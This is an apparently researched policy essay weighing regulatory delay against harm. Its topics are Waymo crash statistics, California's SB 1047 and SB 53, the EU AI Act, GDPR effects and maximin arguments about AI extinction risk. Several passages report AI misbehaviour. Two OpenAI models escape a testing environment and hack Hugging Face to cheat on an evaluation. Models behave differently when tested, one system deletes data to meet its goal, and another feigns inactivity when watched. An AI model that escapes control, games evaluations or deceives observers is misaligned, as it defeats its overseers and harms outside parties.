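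The human benchmark comes from police crash records for passenger vehicles in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Roughly a third of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for these. It counts its own crashes no matter who caused them.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
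| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts are approximate because they are calculated from Waymo's percentages. The intervals treat crashes as random events and the human rate as exactly known, so they account for chance but not for a poor choice of benchmark. That choice matters a great deal, because the human injury rate that Waymo uses for San Francisco is more than three times the one it uses for Phoenix, and a city-wide average would make Waymo look better or worse depending on where in the city its passengers go.

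In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, published an outside study of Waymo's driverless cars covering 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed incidents too minor for a person to report to the police, which left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a rate 68% lower than for humans for all such crashes and 81% lower for those with injuries. The overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there.

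Modern cars are safer than old ones, which could account for some of the difference between Waymo's safety record and that of human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested this with insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

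Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that "safer than humans" is still an unlivable standard. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to build one for sober, attentive drivers. The average driver is still the right comparison for estimating forgone benefits, because robotaxis replace the drivers a city actually has, but a regulator deciding how safe the cars should be can reasonably set a higher standard.

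Waymo seems to have passed RAND's 75% mark, at least for injuries, with a very small fleet, though Kalra and Groves had thought rapid improvement without wide deployment implausible. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes an earlier comparison by Waymo's researchers, which found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million driverless miles, about two millionths of what Americans drive in a year. The reduction has hardly changed in the 264 million miles since. The two analyses used somewhat different benchmarks, and Waymo has moved into new cities, so the cars may have improved more than the figures suggest. If other companies can also improve quickly with small fleets, a strict standard leads to far fewer deaths than Kalra and Groves estimated.

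### Too few miles to judge deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a good safety record says little about them. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive to prove itself. If the cars kill nobody, the distance needed for 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers is

miles = 3.0 ÷ human deaths per mile

At a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the calculation gives 275 million miles if there are no deaths, about 435 million with one death, and about 578 million with two. Waymo must have passed the first of these totals in the summer of 2026, since it was already driving more than 4 million miles a week in March.

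People have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Few people would blame the Waymo, but a count of deaths that ignores fault has to include his. Waymo says its cars haven't driven enough miles for it to report deaths separately. It groups them with serious injuries, and the reduction in that combined category is large but based on about three crashes.

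Other serious crashes have followed a similar pattern. On 16 November a car hit a Waymo that had stopped at an intersection in Phoenix and pushed it into another Waymo. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reports that three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries, apparently the driver who hit the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or opened an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, which it has cut by only 48%, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

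### The price of a year's delay

Suppose self-driving cars take over one percentage point of American driving each year for ten years, and cut deaths on those miles by 80%, about as much as Waymo cuts injuries. Without delay, their share is 1% in the first year and 10% in the tenth. If they start a year late, it is zero in the first year and 9% in the tenth. Over the decade, the delay loses the equivalent of one year at a 10% share:

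lives lost = yearly road deaths × share of driving in the tenth year × reduction in deaths

This is 42,900 annual deaths × 0.10 × 0.80, or about 3,400 lives. The table shows results for different speeds of adoption and reductions in deaths.

| Share of driving gained each year | 10% fewer deaths | 50% fewer deaths | 80% fewer deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **0.1 points** | 40 | 210 | 340 |
| **1 point** | 430 | 2,100 | 3,400 |
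| **2 points** | 860 | 4,300 | 6,900 |

RAND's early scenario averages two points a year, so it belongs in the bottom row. Actual adoption is far below the top row. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo drives about 0.0065% of American miles. If it cut deaths by 80%, stopping it for a year at that size would lead to about two more deaths. Waymo estimates that it prevents one serious-injury crash every eight days, so there would also be about 45 more of those. Almost all of the large number therefore comes from future growth, which nobody has measured. The table's figures are also a little high because they use the 2022 death rate, which was near the top of its range for the past decade.

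The formula also assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving. Some replace a train ride or a walk, and some are empty trips between passengers. Waymo has 18% as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, so injuries fall as long as more than 18 of every 100 robotaxi miles replace human driving. If 60 do, the benefit per mile is about half what the headline figure implies.

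A local rule may also delay the overall benefits of self-driving cars less than it appears to. When New York City gave Waymo its first testing permit in August 2025, it required a trained specialist behind the wheel, and state law did not allow the company to run a taxi service without one. But Waymo has only a few thousand cars. If it is short of cars rather than of cities that will accept them, it will use the cars it can't run in New York in another city, whose residents will get the benefit instead. National restrictions, or local ones that discourage investment in new cars, would reduce the total benefit.

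### Cruise and the risk of moving too early

Kalra warned in 2017 that a backlash against one crash could "grind the industry to a halt" and lead to more deaths than any delay would. She therefore thought the cars should probably be released when they were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Later that month California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road across the country, and at the end of 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

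For Cruise, early release ended in a much longer delay than a cautious regulator would have imposed. The rest of the industry did not halt, and Waymo opened in Los Angeles in 2023 and in Austin the next year. Cruise's concealment probably did as much damage as the collision, because officials could no longer rely on what the company told them about safety, so the case supports being honest with officials at least as much as it supports waiting.

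Another danger of early release is a shared software fault. A fleet running the same program repeats a mistake in every city, whereas a human driver who misunderstands a traffic rule endangers the people nearby. In Atlanta, Austin and other places, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. Waymo installed a correction by 17 November 2025 and recalled the software that December. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 the federal road safety agency opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents came after the correction.

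Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so crash rates would not have revealed this fault. A more general failure would show up in them fairly quickly. At 4 million miles a week, the rates in Waymo's data imply about three injury crashes a week, compared with about fifteen for human drivers over the same distance. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, the change would probably be obvious within two weeks, though several people would have been hurt by then. Trial and error can work here, provided the company can then fix the fault or park the cars.

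### Staged permits

California regulates self-driving cars in stages, a middle course between free release and a ban. Companies first test with a safety driver, then without one, and need further permission before offering the cars to the public. A separate agency, the Public Utilities Commission, issues permits for carrying passengers, beginning with pilot programmes.

Each stage produced evidence for the next. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used both agencies' records to compare human Uber drivers in San Francisco with supervised and driverless cars. The records covered only about a million driverless miles from Waymo and three quarters of a million from Cruise, but that was enough to suggest that Cruise's cars crashed more often.

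Permits also limit the harm if regulators misjudge a car's safety. If Waymo's cars had turned out to be twice as dangerous as human drivers, the first 7.1 million miles would have led to roughly 27 extra injury crashes and perhaps a 10% chance of an extra death. Those miles gave regulators strong evidence about injuries. Companies could never have met a rule requiring proof about deaths before any driverless trip, since Kalra and Paddock calculated that the test fleets of the time would need decades or even centuries to supply it. Because each company held its own permits, California could stop Cruise without stopping Waymo.

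### What made the benefit measurable

Crashes per mile measure much the same thing for a self-driving car as for a human driver, and police had been recording human crashes for decades before the first robotaxi. Injury crashes are common enough to compare after a few million miles, and people notice them immediately. Crash reports also give a time and place, so outsiders can check them against other records.

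Reporting laws supply only part of the data needed to calculate crash rates. California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report crashes since 2014, and a federal order has done so nationally since 2021. But the federal order is mainly for finding defects and does not require companies to report how far they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but its competitors do not. IIHS could therefore count 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate for either. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares which types of crash happen, a method that covers every company but cannot show whether any of them crashes less than a human. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Requiring every operator to report its mileage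 would fix much of this problem without keeping any cars off the road.

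## Frontier AI laws in California and Europe and the benefits they are said to forgo

Opponents of frontier AI laws also say that these would deprive people of valuable technology, but they have no measure of the loss comparable to crashes per mile. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, relied partly on this argument when he vetoed the state's first frontier AI bill in 2024. The European Union passed its AI Act the same year and has since postponed some of its most demanding requirements.

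### SB 1047

The California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. It covered AI models that took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered some modified versions, if the extra training cost more than $10 million.

The developer of such a model would have had to write a safety plan, follow it, and hire outside auditors every year. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, describes this as a form of liability for developers. Companies would also have had to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by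 Silicon Valley* (2024).

The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it did not require a permit. It was much less strict than Stewart's prohibitory version of precaution because developers did not have to prove that harm was impossible.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, said that society had a habit of waiting for technology to do harm and then wringing its hands. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the bill's supporters. The legal scholar Matthew Tokson has defended the bill using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

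Opponents predicted that California would lose technology and companies. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as the industry's global hub. OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Others said the bill would help China, or that developers would stop publishing open-weight models for fear of being sued over how other people used them.

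California could lose its position in AI without the public losing AI's benefits. If a company moves to Texas and builds the same model there, California loses tax revenue, but patients and consumers still get the same benefits. Moving would not have helped the company much, since the bill applied to anyone who did business in California.

The worry about open-weight models was more serious. A safety plan and an audit have a fairly predictable cost. If they cost $5 million, they would add 5% to the cost of a $100 million model, and less to a more expensive one. Liability has no upper limit, and a company that earns nothing from a free model has little reason to accept that risk. But nobody knew which models developers would have withheld, or what the public would lose as a result.

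### The governor's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. So he accepted weak precaution but objected to the bill's criteria for which models it covered.

Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. This argument from countervailing risk works only if state oversight of large models would make people less careful about small ones, and Newsom offered no evidence that it would. The bill could also have had an ancillary benefit, because it would have created a nine-member state board for frontier models, which might have noticed a dangerous small model sooner than anyone else.

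Newsom also warned that the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". He objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

These reasons conflict, because the concern that small models may be dangerous is a reason for the law to cover more models, while the complaint about basic functions is a reason to cover fewer. Regulating by use would also miss some of the dangers Wiener had in mind. The same model that drafts letters for an office may also help a criminal break into a power company, and the criminal would not report that use to regulators.

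Newsom's remaining demand, that rules rest on evidence about how AI is developing, is harder to answer. But much of that evidence belongs to the companies, and a state can hardly collect it without a law requiring them to disclose it.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. Wiener put them into a narrower bill, SB 53. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called the bill a light-touch approach that relied on transparency. Legislators narrowed it further before it passed, for example by removing the attorney general's power to change which developers it covered. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

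| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and have it audited | Publish it and follow it, if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Ability to shut down | Required for models the developer controls | Not required |
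| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 contains little that could delay a product, and some groups that would be expected to oppose SB 1047 approve of SB 53. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes the free-market case for it, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. Both think tanks usually distrust regulation. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

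There is little evidence so far about the law's effects. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that AI made striking advances in the year after the law passed. A large slowdown is therefore unlikely, although nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without the law.

The law did not cover the first serious incident that tested it. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to find information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's government said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. SB 53 generally counts a loss of control as an incident only if it injures or kills someone. SB 1047 would probably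 have required a report if the models were large enough, because it included cases in which a model acts on its own in a way that raises the risk of critical harm. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company's new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is some of the best available evidence that safety measures slow development, but SB 53 did not cause the delay, because OpenAI adopted the safeguards itself after an accident. A law requiring the same safeguards of every company might burden OpenAI's smaller competitors more than OpenAI, as one executive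 told Quiroz-Gutierrez.

In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state has also gone beyond transparency by adopting, in September, what the governor's office describes as the country's first standards for independent audits of AI (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, 2026).

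The Carnegie report describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. But outsiders will see only part of that evidence, because the law exempts incident reports and companies' assessments of internal risks from California's public records law. Officials are due to publish the first yearly summary of incidents in 2027.

### What a compute threshold misses

Both California bills used the amount of computing used to train a model as a proxy for its danger. Legislators like this proxy because a developer can calculate it before training begins and it exempts universities and small companies, which cannot afford to train a model with 10^26 operations.

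On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data that cast doubt on SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that set performance records. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026), adds that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts. Another user replied that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded the threshold.

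For many leading models, the threshold brings neither much burden nor much protection. A company that has trained one model above the threshold still counts as a frontier developer, but SB 53 does not require it to publish a report on a new model that stays below. SB 1047 would not have required safety plans or audits for such a model either. Its opponents overestimated how much of the industry's best work it would restrict, and its supporters overestimated how much of the danger it would cover. Newsom was right that models below the threshold could be as dangerous as those above it, but these are general-purpose models, not the specialized systems he had in mind.

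The problem will grow. The Reason Foundation puts the usual pace of progress at a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. At that rate,

computing needed for the same ability = 10^26 × 0.5^(months passed ÷ 16)

After 32 months a developer could match a 10^26 model with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and after 64 months with about 6 × 10^24. A fixed threshold would exclude the new model but still cover the old one, which by then would be far from the frontier.

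Lowering California's compute threshold would help for a time. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, and it lets the European Commission add smaller models that are just as capable. This power makes the rules harder to escape, but a developer near the threshold cannot be sure in advance whether they will apply. California faces the same tradeoff. Its Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes a yearly review of the law's definitions. The review must consider how easily a developer can tell before training whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

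OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies pace themselves by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the main stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responds that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss does not capture improvements made after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities because the company improved them afterwards with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Anthropic would instead combine tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI contributes to building its successors.

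Such tests measure danger more directly than a count of operations does, but they are harder to check, and a model may perform differently when it detects a test. A legislator could use computing or revenue to decide which companies must run the tests, and use the results to decide which models need stricter handling. The burden on most developers would be small, because only a model with worrying results would be delayed.

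### Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates mostly by use, as Newsom wanted California to do. It bans a few practices and imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The makers of these systems must manage risks, keep detailed records and allow for human oversight, and some must have an outside body check the product before they sell it.

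Critics say rules like these keep new products from Europeans, who have had to wait for several. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans and Britons in March 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information about privacy. Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024 because of a dispute over training on users' posts, and launched it the following March. Apple withheld its AI features from European iPhones until spring 2025, about five months after Americans got them, and blamed a competition law, the Digital Markets Act.

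The AI Act did not cause any of these delays. Bard reached the EU a year before the Act was finalized, and the other two disputes were about privacy and competition. The cases still show that European regulation can delay an AI product by four to nine months. The loss to users was probably modest, because most could use a competing chatbot in the meantime.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so their enforcement cannot have delayed any product. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies may still have held products back in anticipation of the duties, but a critic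 would need to identify those products and show that their makers had no other reason to delay them.

The European Commission proposed the postponement mainly because the technical standards were late. Without them, companies would have to comply without knowing what an inspector would accept, a burden that brings no added safety. But because of the delay, a job applicant whom faulty software rejects in 2027 loses up to 16 months of protection, and will probably never know that the software made a mistake. The people who bear this risk are as hard to identify as those who lose when a regulator delays a useful product.

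### Apps after Europe's privacy law

The best measurement of how regulation affects new software comes from an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and restricts how companies collect and use personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect.

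Many apps have hardly any users, so the economists examined whether losing a third of them matters. They modeled how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch one, and estimated that in the long run GDPR reduces both app use and consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, by about a third.

The estimate is so large because developers cannot tell beforehand which apps will succeed. Suppose one new app in a thousand becomes very popular. If launches fall from 100,000 to 50,000, people lose 50 popular apps, and nobody can identify which ones. If developers could predict success, they would drop only the weakest ideas, and users would lose very little.

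The study does not show that GDPR made people worse off overall, because its model puts no value on privacy. If an app that secretly sells its users' locations leaves the store, the model counts that as a loss to them, even though the law aimed to stop such practices. Judging the law as a whole would require knowing what people would pay for the added privacy, which the researchers did not try to estimate. The Play Store also serves the whole world, so there was no unaffected market to compare it with, and the estimates of app exit and entry depend heavily on timing.

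The finding applies better to some AI rules than to others. Thousands of small companies make software for hiring, lending and education. Like app developers, they have little money for compliance and little idea which product will succeed, so the EU's duties for high-risk systems could well drive many of them away. SB 53 imposes its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and having to publish a safety plan is unlikely to make any of them leave the business.

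### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, makes the general case against such rules in his book *Permissionless Innovation*. He thinks people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that the invention will do serious harm, and that society can deal with lesser problems as they appear. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, applied the idea to AI in 2019, urging governments to reject the precautionary principle and adopt an "innovation principle", under which speculative worries should not hold back concrete benefits.

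The GDPR study supports part of this argument. If nobody can predict which inventions will succeed, a regulator who asks for justification in advance will discourage some of the best ones along with the worst. Thierer's favourite example is the early internet, because few people in the 1990s could have told an official what it would be good for.

But ITIF's distinction between speculative harms and concrete benefits is doubtful. The benefits of a technology that nobody has built are as speculative as its harms. A company that wants to release a model can usually demonstrate what it can do for customers, while evidence of harm appears only after people use it. A rule based only on demonstrated effects will therefore favour release even when the harms are larger.

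Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, calls ITIF's innovation principle a mirror image of the strictest form of precaution. Each holds that no gain can outweigh one kind of loss, so the two cannot be reconciled. Europe has a milder innovation principle, which an industry group has promoted since 2013. It requires officials to assess fully how a proposed rule would affect innovation. Kaivanto points out that this is compatible with weak precaution, which already requires that protective measures be worth their cost.

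### When restriction pays

Kaivanto turns the two mild principles into a single decision rule. It uses the ratio of the expected costs of the two possible mistakes:

R = (chance that the product is safe × benefit lost by blocking it) ÷ (chance that it is dangerous × harm done by allowing it)

R is the expected loss from wrongful delay divided by the expected loss from wrongful approval. If R is small enough, the regulator should block the product at once, which Kaivanto calls a red light. If R is large enough, the regulator should allow the product, a green light. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor, an amber light.

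Suppose a product would bring $1 billion in benefits if it is safe and do $50 billion in damage if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 1%. R is then 0.99 ÷ 0.5, or about 2. If the damage would be $200 billion, R is about 0.5. When scientists cannot tell safe products from dangerous ones, the amber range disappears and the dividing line is 1, so the regulator should allow the product in the first case and block it in the second.

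Better evidence makes waiting worthwhile. In the theory behind the model, a regulator should block a product if the evidence is more than R times as likely to come from a dangerous product as from a safe one. If R is 2, moderately bad test results are enough to justify a ban. Tests are useful only when R is not too extreme, because at 0.001 even very reassuring results would not justify release, and at 1,000 hardly any result would justify a ban.

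Regulators can keep a product in the amber range by testing it in a sandbox, a trial limited in time and number of users. The trial shows whether the product is dangerous and limits the damage if it is. Kaivanto doubts that sandboxes suit general-purpose models, because nobody can credibly estimate the cost of a mistake for a product with so many uses. That is a problem for the whole method, because regulators need those costs to calculate R.

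Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, ask what a regulator should do when developers are more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm to bystanders. They propose a two-stage policy. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release its system to everyone or must try it on a limited group. After a trial, it uses the results to permit a wider release or order a withdrawal.

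A simple example shows when the trial is worthwhile. An AI system would bring society $10 billion a year for five years, but there is a 20% chance that it is harmful and also does $60 billion of damage a year. Both figures are proportional to the number of users. A one-year trial with 5% of the eventual users is enough to find out whether the system is harmful. The trial year has an expected value of 0.05 × (10 − 0.2 × 60) = −$0.1 billion. In the remaining four years, society gets $10 billion a year if the system proves safe, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 × 4 = $32 billion. The total is $31.9 billion.

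The table gives the expected value of each policy in billions of dollars.

| Chance that it is harmful | Full release, no withdrawal possible | Full release, withdrawal after a year if harmful | Trial on 5% of users for a year | No use for a year, then a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **2%** | 44.0 | 48.0 | 39.6 | 39.2 |
| **10%** | 20.0 | 40.0 | 36.2 | 36.0 |
| **20%** | −10.0 | 30.0 | 31.9 | 32.0 |

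If the system can be withdrawn, immediate release is best at a 2% or 10% chance of harm, and at 10% a trial forgoes $3.8 billion. If it cannot be withdrawn, the trial is better by $16.2 billion at a 10% chance of harm, but requiring one at 2% forgoes $4.4 billion. Thierer's default and the precautionary one can each be right, depending on two numbers and on whether the release is reversible.

Economists usually prefer a tax on harm to a rule like this one, because a company that pays for the damage has a reason to prevent it. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax can fail when the developer thinks harm is less likely than society does. Suppose society puts the chance of harm at 20% and the developer puts it at 5%. If the tax equals the damage, $60 billion a year, the developer expects to pay only 5% of that, or $3 billion, and releases a system from which society expects a net loss of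 $2 billion a year. The tax would have to be $240 billion for the developer to expect to pay $12 billion, the harm that society expects. The regulator could calculate that tax only if it knew the developer's private estimate of the risk, which it does not need to know to require a trial.

A trial helps only if it reveals the danger. In the economists' model, a trial may be too small to be informative, and some harms appear only in the long run. If the trial in the example had a 50% chance of producing an answer, and the regulator blocked the system whenever it produced none, the trial's value in the last row would fall from $31.9 billion to $15.9 billion. A policy that begins with the first users would also have started too late to prevent the Hugging Face hack, because OpenAI's models did their damage during an internal evaluation, before any decision about release.

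The last column of the table resembles the case that Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, society gradually learns whether a new technology will be disastrous, and an industry that has already adopted it may be unable to go back, so waiting has a value of its own. At a 10% chance of harm, immediate and irreversible adoption has an expected gain of $20 billion, but waiting a year is worth $36 billion. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up as people learn more. They also find that if the damage would be large and grow with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because more of what society could lose lies in the future.

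This conclusion depends on people being able to learn about a technology's harms without using it. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast it with the work of the economist Joshua Gans, in whose model people learn about the harms by adopting the technology, which can justify spreading it faster if adoption is reversible. AI developers can learn some things in a laboratory, such as whether a model can find software flaws, but they learn how criminals will combine it with other tools mostly after it is in use. Giving limited access through the developer's own computers provides some of that knowledge and, unlike an open-weight release, allows the developer to withdraw the model later.

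## Extinction risk without known probabilities and the rule of avoiding the worst case

A developer can withdraw a model after a bad trial only if people still control it. Some researchers fear that AI could cause human extinction, leaving nobody to correct the failure. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

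The statement gives no probability and proposes no law, but it raises doubt about how far the arsenic case generalizes. In that case, Sunstein compared risks of similar size, with dozens of deaths on each side. If leaving AI unregulated might end humanity, strict controls may be justified even at very high cost.

### Rawls's conditions

The usual philosophical argument for this view relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes, not their probabilities. It therefore suits Knightian uncertainty, in which people know what might happen but cannot say how likely it is. The philosopher Jon Elster gave the example of a political scientist who could be persuaded to state the odds that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on the number.

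John Rawls, who made the rule famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought it made sense only in special circumstances. He named three conditions:

1. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
2. The person choosing cares very little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could end in ways that the person could hardly accept.

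In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions. When all three hold and the danger is realistic, society should take precautions against the worst case. In his example, option A means you will either receive $100 or be shot, and option B means you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the odds, nearly everyone would choose B, because an extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot. But if you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, and that B would almost certainly end in the slap, you might well choose A.

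The conditions are meant to answer critics who say that anyone could use precaution to stop any activity, however beneficial, by naming some fanciful danger. Gardiner thinks climate change meets them because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilizing emissions is large but manageable. Sunstein disputes that the cost is manageable, because very aggressive cuts would raise energy prices and probably push many people into unemployment and poverty. He also says that genetically modified crops and nuclear power, two other dangers to which philosophers have applied such reasoning, now look like badly dated examples.

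### Is the danger realistic?

Extinction is clearly an outcome people could hardly accept, but whether AI might realistically cause it is more contentious. To judge this, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his account, the philosopher David Resnik would look for scientific arguments such as precedents, analogies and coherence with what people already know. A danger that passes this test can still be very unlikely.

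AI passes this test at least in part. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face set a precedent for AI systems acting against their developer's wishes, but nobody has yet seen a system that could resist every attempt to stop it.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that might threaten humanity. He concludes that people who dismiss the danger have a heavier burden of proof than people who warn of it.

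This is a good argument for studying the danger and preparing for it, but it would be a much weaker argument for a particular restriction. No developer could show that a new model had less than a one in 10 million chance of causing extinction, so a regulator who made that a condition of release would in effect ban all new models. The low threshold also applies to any catastrophe that the restriction itself might cause.

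### The dispute over extinction estimates

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) directs his maximin argument at Narayanan and Kapoor. He reports their view that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also say that AI-caused extinction would be so unlike any past event that history offers no basis for estimating its probability.

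Tokson replies that their principle would invalidate a great many existing laws, and that governments already act on rough guesses about pandemics and the climate. He also thinks people can estimate the risk by breaking it into three steps: AI would have to become generally more capable than humans, have aims that conflict with ours, and then destroy us. He finds precedents for each step. Machines already beat people at chess and Go. One AI system, trained to sort data quickly, deleted the data because that was quickest, and another learned to pretend it was inactive when researchers were watching. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

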